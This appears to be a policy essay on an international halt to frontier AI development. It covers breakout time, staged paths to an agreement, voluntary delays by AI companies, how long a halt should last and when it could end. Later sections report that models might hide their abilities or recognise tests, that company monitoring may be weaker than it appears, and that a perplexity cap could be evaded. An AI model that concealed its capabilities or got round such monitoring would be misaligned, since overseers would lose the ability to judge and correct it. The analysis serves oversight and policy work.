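In other ways, AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Uranium enrichment has only a limited civilian market, but millions of businesses want AI chips, and companies expect to earn trillions of dollars from better models. A thief can copy a finished model in hours. Seismic stations in other countries detected North Korea's first nuclear test, but a successful training run produces no such signal. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

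If advocates of a halt are right that the world could not survive even one violation, an agreement with the compliance record of the Chemical Weapons Convention would delay the danger but might not prevent it.

### Breakout time

A state that decided to break the agreement would need time to build what it had promised not to build. Arms-control experts call this breakout time. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed two or three months to produce enough uranium for one bomb. The deal aimed to lengthen that to at least a year. A longer breakout time gives other countries more chance to notice and respond.

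For AI, it depends heavily on whether the chips still exist. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so the table uses 10^28 FLOP, ten times Aguirre's proposed cap, only as an illustration. It also assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Chips available (H100-equivalents) | Example | Time to perform 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low end of MIRI's guess at how many chips would escape monitoring | 32 years |
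| 500,000 | High end of that guess | 8 months |
| 2.8 million | China's supply at the end of 2025, including chips rented abroad | 6 weeks |
| 14 million | The American share at the end of 2025 | 8 days |

Real projects would take longer, because engineers would have to remove the monitoring equipment, reconnect the chips and find a training method that worked at that scale. Even so, the last two rows leave little time to respond. The MIRI draft's deadlines for answering a complaint and admitting inspectors add up to six days, so a country could use up much of the warning time just by following the procedure. The draft's strict rules on withdrawal would not help, because a government that wanted to race would be unlikely to withdraw legally.

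Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might raise breakout time to a decade or more. Rebuilding them would also be hard to hide. Partial cuts would achieve little. China would have to give up about 99 percent of its chips to lengthen its breakout time from six weeks to ten years.

The proposal would still keep the chips, partly because supervised use gives countries a reason to join. Demanding that they scrap equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably end the negotiations. But keeping the chips also makes the agreement easier to break.

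One possible compromise is for governments to move large clusters to third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. Another is to license new chips, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, but require several countries to approve each renewal. Moving clusters needs no new technology, but the United States and China would have to place some of their most valuable equipment on another country's territory.

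Better algorithms would shorten breakout time under either approach. If the necessary computation fell threefold a year, China's breakout time would fall from six weeks to less than five days in two years. Governments would therefore need to know how far a secret project could have got. MIRI discusses a supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a hidden one might have and try to match the progress such a project could make. Its results would help governments judge how much warning they had left, but if it succeeded too well, it would create the system they were trying to prevent.

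## How a halt would start, how long it would last and how it would end

The MIRI draft describes an agreement already in force. How governments would reach such an agreement is less settled, and people who agree that a halt will be necessary disagree about when it should begin. Some want to stop now, while others would prepare the means to stop and use them when a warning sign appears.

### Now, or at a warning sign

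Scher and colleagues want an early halt because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities. Proof of danger may come too late, after chips have spread to more places. They also worry about secret state facilities. Large ones probably did not exist in 2025, when they wrote, but they expect that governments may build some after recognising what superintelligence would mean for national security.

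Recent forecasts show how hard it would be to stop just in time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecaster who expected this soonest had previously given it an even chance of happening before 2029. After METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, the whole group thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The group favours a slowdown, so a sceptic may discount the date, but a single new estimate had moved the forecast by about a year.

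The case for delaying a halt is that it would use up political will and research time, both of which may be scarce. If voters and companies would tolerate a halt for only two years, one that began in 2023 would have ended before any model broke into Hugging Face. Safety researchers would also have spent those two years on early models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei compares studying the alignment of such models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

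Both points were stronger in 2023 than they are now, since current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. Political will can also grow. Safety became a major public issue in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned with a public warning, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Lifland thinks pausing now would itself help by showing China that the United States was serious. But supporters of an early halt would have to keep it popular through years in which nothing visibly went wrong.

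A plan to stop later depends on someone noticing the warning sign. OpenAI noticed one quickly in its Astra model. Evaluators had been seeing large advances for a few days when the company concluded one evening that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic's experience is less reassuring. METR thought it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but did not publish this view until 5 November, sixteen weeks later. At the recent rate of progress, the length of tasks that models can complete nearly doubles in that time. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous report. Governments that prefer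 to wait should therefore agree on the trigger beforehand and have someone other than the developer measure whether models have reached it. They should set the trigger well below the level they fear, because inspectors would need time to start work.

### Six stages towards a halt

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes one way to get from the present situation to a full agreement. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

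1. *First steps.* The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries begin to track chips, declare some of what they find and fund research on verification.
2. *Regular disclosure.* Senior officials get secure lines of communication. Once a year, each side confidentially tells the other what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on, and where its data centres are. It does not have to reveal model weights or algorithms. Each also gives notice of very large training runs before they begin.
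3. *Negotiation and trials.* The two countries negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking how chips are used. Other countries make their own safety commitments.
4. *The halt.* The agreement takes effect.
5. *Preparation for superintelligence.* Researchers work on alignment while governments deal with misuse, unemployment, concentration of power and threats to international stability. Countries also make critical infrastructure more resilient.
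6. *Controlled development.* The world builds superintelligence using the solutions found in the fifth stage, and keeps the safety institutions.

The United States and China had completed parts of the first two stages by December 2026 with their incident channel and regular dialogue. They had announced no measures for declaring chips or giving advance notice of training runs.

Nobody has to stop training AI models until the fourth stage, and the appendix gives no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next. This fits poorly with the argument for stopping early. Arms-control talks often take years, and if Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is right, AI may be doing most AI research before the third stage ends.

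Governments could save time by preparing for several stages at once. Scher and colleagues suggest many measures that one country could begin today. It could map its AI chips and smuggling routes, pay for trial inspections that use satellite pictures, and develop chip controls that owners cannot easily remove. A government team could assess new models and decide in advance what to do when a developer reaches each milestone. Officials should know where the clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents are before an agreement takes effect. Companies could install cameras and devices that limit connections between chips, so that inspectors would only have to check them.

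Hardly any of these preparations commit a government to a halt. People who want to stop now and people who want to wait for a warning sign both need them, so their disagreement is no reason to delay preparing.

### What voluntary delays have shown

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The company described the slowdown in unusual detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

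Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then decided case by case which work could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Safety research was due to move to the more secure systems first.

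OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. If an alert now suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra and reserve the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. So a company can stop a good deal of dangerous work within days. But OpenAI alone decided when to resume, and its only condition for restarting the largest run was that it wanted more evidence of alignment.

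Anthropic's six-week delay was preventive. Amodei writes that no incident prompted it, and that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would use its chips for post-training during the delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is so, though evaluators inside the company probably could.

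Even if the delay is entirely genuine, Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which simulates how better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI. The estimate compares when the simulated developer reaches dangerous capabilities with and without the delay. The model's results vary widely because its assumptions are uncertain.

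The figure is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. During the six weeks, its staff and existing models can keep improving their methods, and the new model will benefit from those improvements when training begins. A much simpler calculation than Lifland's gives a similar answer. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the present one does, a 42-day delay would lose about 2.5 days of progress (42 × 0.06).

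Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would have more effect if the company kept to it, because it would apply again to every new frontier model. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These results support MIRI's view that a halt has to cover research as well as training, at least when the halt is short.

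### A few years or several decades

Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but might also be too short. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that could last for decades, which leaders could end sooner if work on alignment went well. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It thinks people can gain time to prepare, but not prevent superintelligence for ever.

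The length of a halt depends on what people expect to do with the time. In a few years, companies could secure their model weights, inspectors could install their equipment, and researchers could study the faults of existing models. That may be enough for someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved or that AI will soon solve it. Someone who thinks researchers first need a new science of how AI systems form goals will want much longer. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, governments would probably need years to prepare for mass unemployment or for the power that superintelligence could give its owners.

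The table compares halts of four lengths. The third column uses Bostrom's measure, by which each year of delay must cut the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Better methods now make a given amount of compute go three times as far each year. The last two columns show how much further it would go by the end of the halt if restrictions slowed that progress to a third or a tenth of its present pace.

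| Length | Example | Cut in risk needed | Gain at a third of the present pace | Gain at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | The shorter halt Scher and colleagues consider | 3.5 points | 6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 13 years | The AI Futures Project's delay to 2040 | 9 points | 117-fold | 4-fold |
| 20 years | *A Narrow Path* | 14 points | 1,500-fold | 9-fold |
| 30 years | An illustration of "decades" | 21 points | 59,000-fold | 27-fold |

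The last two columns matter because AI capabilities could jump when the limits lifted. If researchers kept finding better methods that nobody could use at scale during the halt, developers would then apply them all at once. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an algorithmic overhang, and therefore proposes delaying the use of new models instead of their training. Unused chips would add to the jump. If a five-year halt restricted neither research nor chip production, methods would improve 243-fold at the present rate. If the stock of chips also doubled every year, developers would end up with nearly 8,000 times as much effective computing power.

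Strong restrictions on research and chips would make this jump much smaller. Regulators could also raise the limit gradually. If they tripled it at each step, getting from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to Aguirre's 10^27 would take seven steps. With six months of testing after each step, that would take three and a half years. If a model behaved badly, they could stop raising the limit or lower it again, provided that no single step produced a model too capable to control.

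Estimates of the economic cost are scarce, and the MIRI draft has none. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000, and at that rate the computing power sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $625 billion. A halt would destroy only part of that value, because owners could go on running existing models. The larger cost would probably be the lost growth from better AI. If better AI would have added one percentage point of growth a year, the world economy would be about 5 percent smaller after a five-year halt, and about 18 percent smaller after a 20-year halt, than it would have been otherwise. The one-point figure is only an assumption, but it shows why a government might accept a five-year halt and refuse a 20-year one.

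### Conditions for ending

Scher and colleagues do not set exact conditions for ending the halt but suggest four: an alignment research field that has solved relevant problems for years, established agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. World leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with unemployment.

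OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score usually means a more capable model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, though less than other kinds of pacing. Developers could cheat, for example by training a model never to use the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses advances made after pre-training. The milestone that would end the limit also still needs a definition.

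Any such condition requires someone to establish that a system is safe, which is already hard with today's models. In August Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument depends heavily on this claim, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned in this way. The company also acknowledges that it could be wrong, since models might hide their abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

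METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They thought the evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

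A regulator could not approve a superintelligence for METR's main reason, limited capability, because a superintelligence would be highly capable by definition. The regulator would have to rely on evidence about alignment and safeguards, which the reviewers found weakest. Years of success with weaker models would help, but they would not prove a superintelligence safe if behaviour can change suddenly with scale.

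The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it asked for no redactions. Amodei concedes that Anthropic is still "choosing what to include and omit" in its own reports. Gyges argues that METR's social ties to AI companies would probably disqualify it under the rules for financial auditors. A judge for an international halt would need its own access to the models, staff from several countries and funding that did not come from developers. It should also publish dissenting opinions, because a forced consensus would hide the disagreement that governments most need to know about.

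### Withdrawal and a halt that never ends

Under the MIRI draft, governments would make the final decision. The agreement has no end date, and changing its main provisions would require the consent of both the United States and China. All members would meet every three years to review it.

Scher and colleagues value this rule because it protects the limits against short-term pressure. It would also let either country keep the halt going by itself. A government that expected to lose a renewed race could always call the evidence of safety insufficient, and because safety is so hard to prove, nobody could show that it was acting in bad faith. Even if the halt had averted a disaster, it might look unnecessary because no disaster had happened. Meanwhile, people would go on dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, if it could have been built safely.

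If the halt instead expired unless both countries renewed it, either could end it by refusing, perhaps just when that country had gained a lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a compromise. Its members had to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. A majority was enough, and letting the treaty lapse was not an option. An AI agreement could require a similar vote after ten years, with the option of raising the limits gradually. The two leading powers would have to accept that other countries could outvote them, which is probably why the draft gives those countries no vote.

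A country that disagreed could leave, but it would have to give a year's notice and give up its large clusters. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions, including military force, if it appeared to be developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms are stricter than the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice. Strict terms make sense against a government that leaves in order to race, but they would also apply to one that leaves because it believes, perhaps correctly, that the alignment problem has been solved.

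They would not stop a great power that was determined to leave. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty would last indefinitely. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia said it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either. An AI agreement could end the same way, with each side blaming the other.

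Scher and colleagues also consider a worse ending, in which leaders come to believe that a hidden project is close to superintelligence and that they cannot stop it. They might then cancel the agreement and try to build superintelligence first, before anyone had met the conditions for ending the halt and possibly because of a mistaken intelligence report. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on how to share and check evidence of hidden projects.
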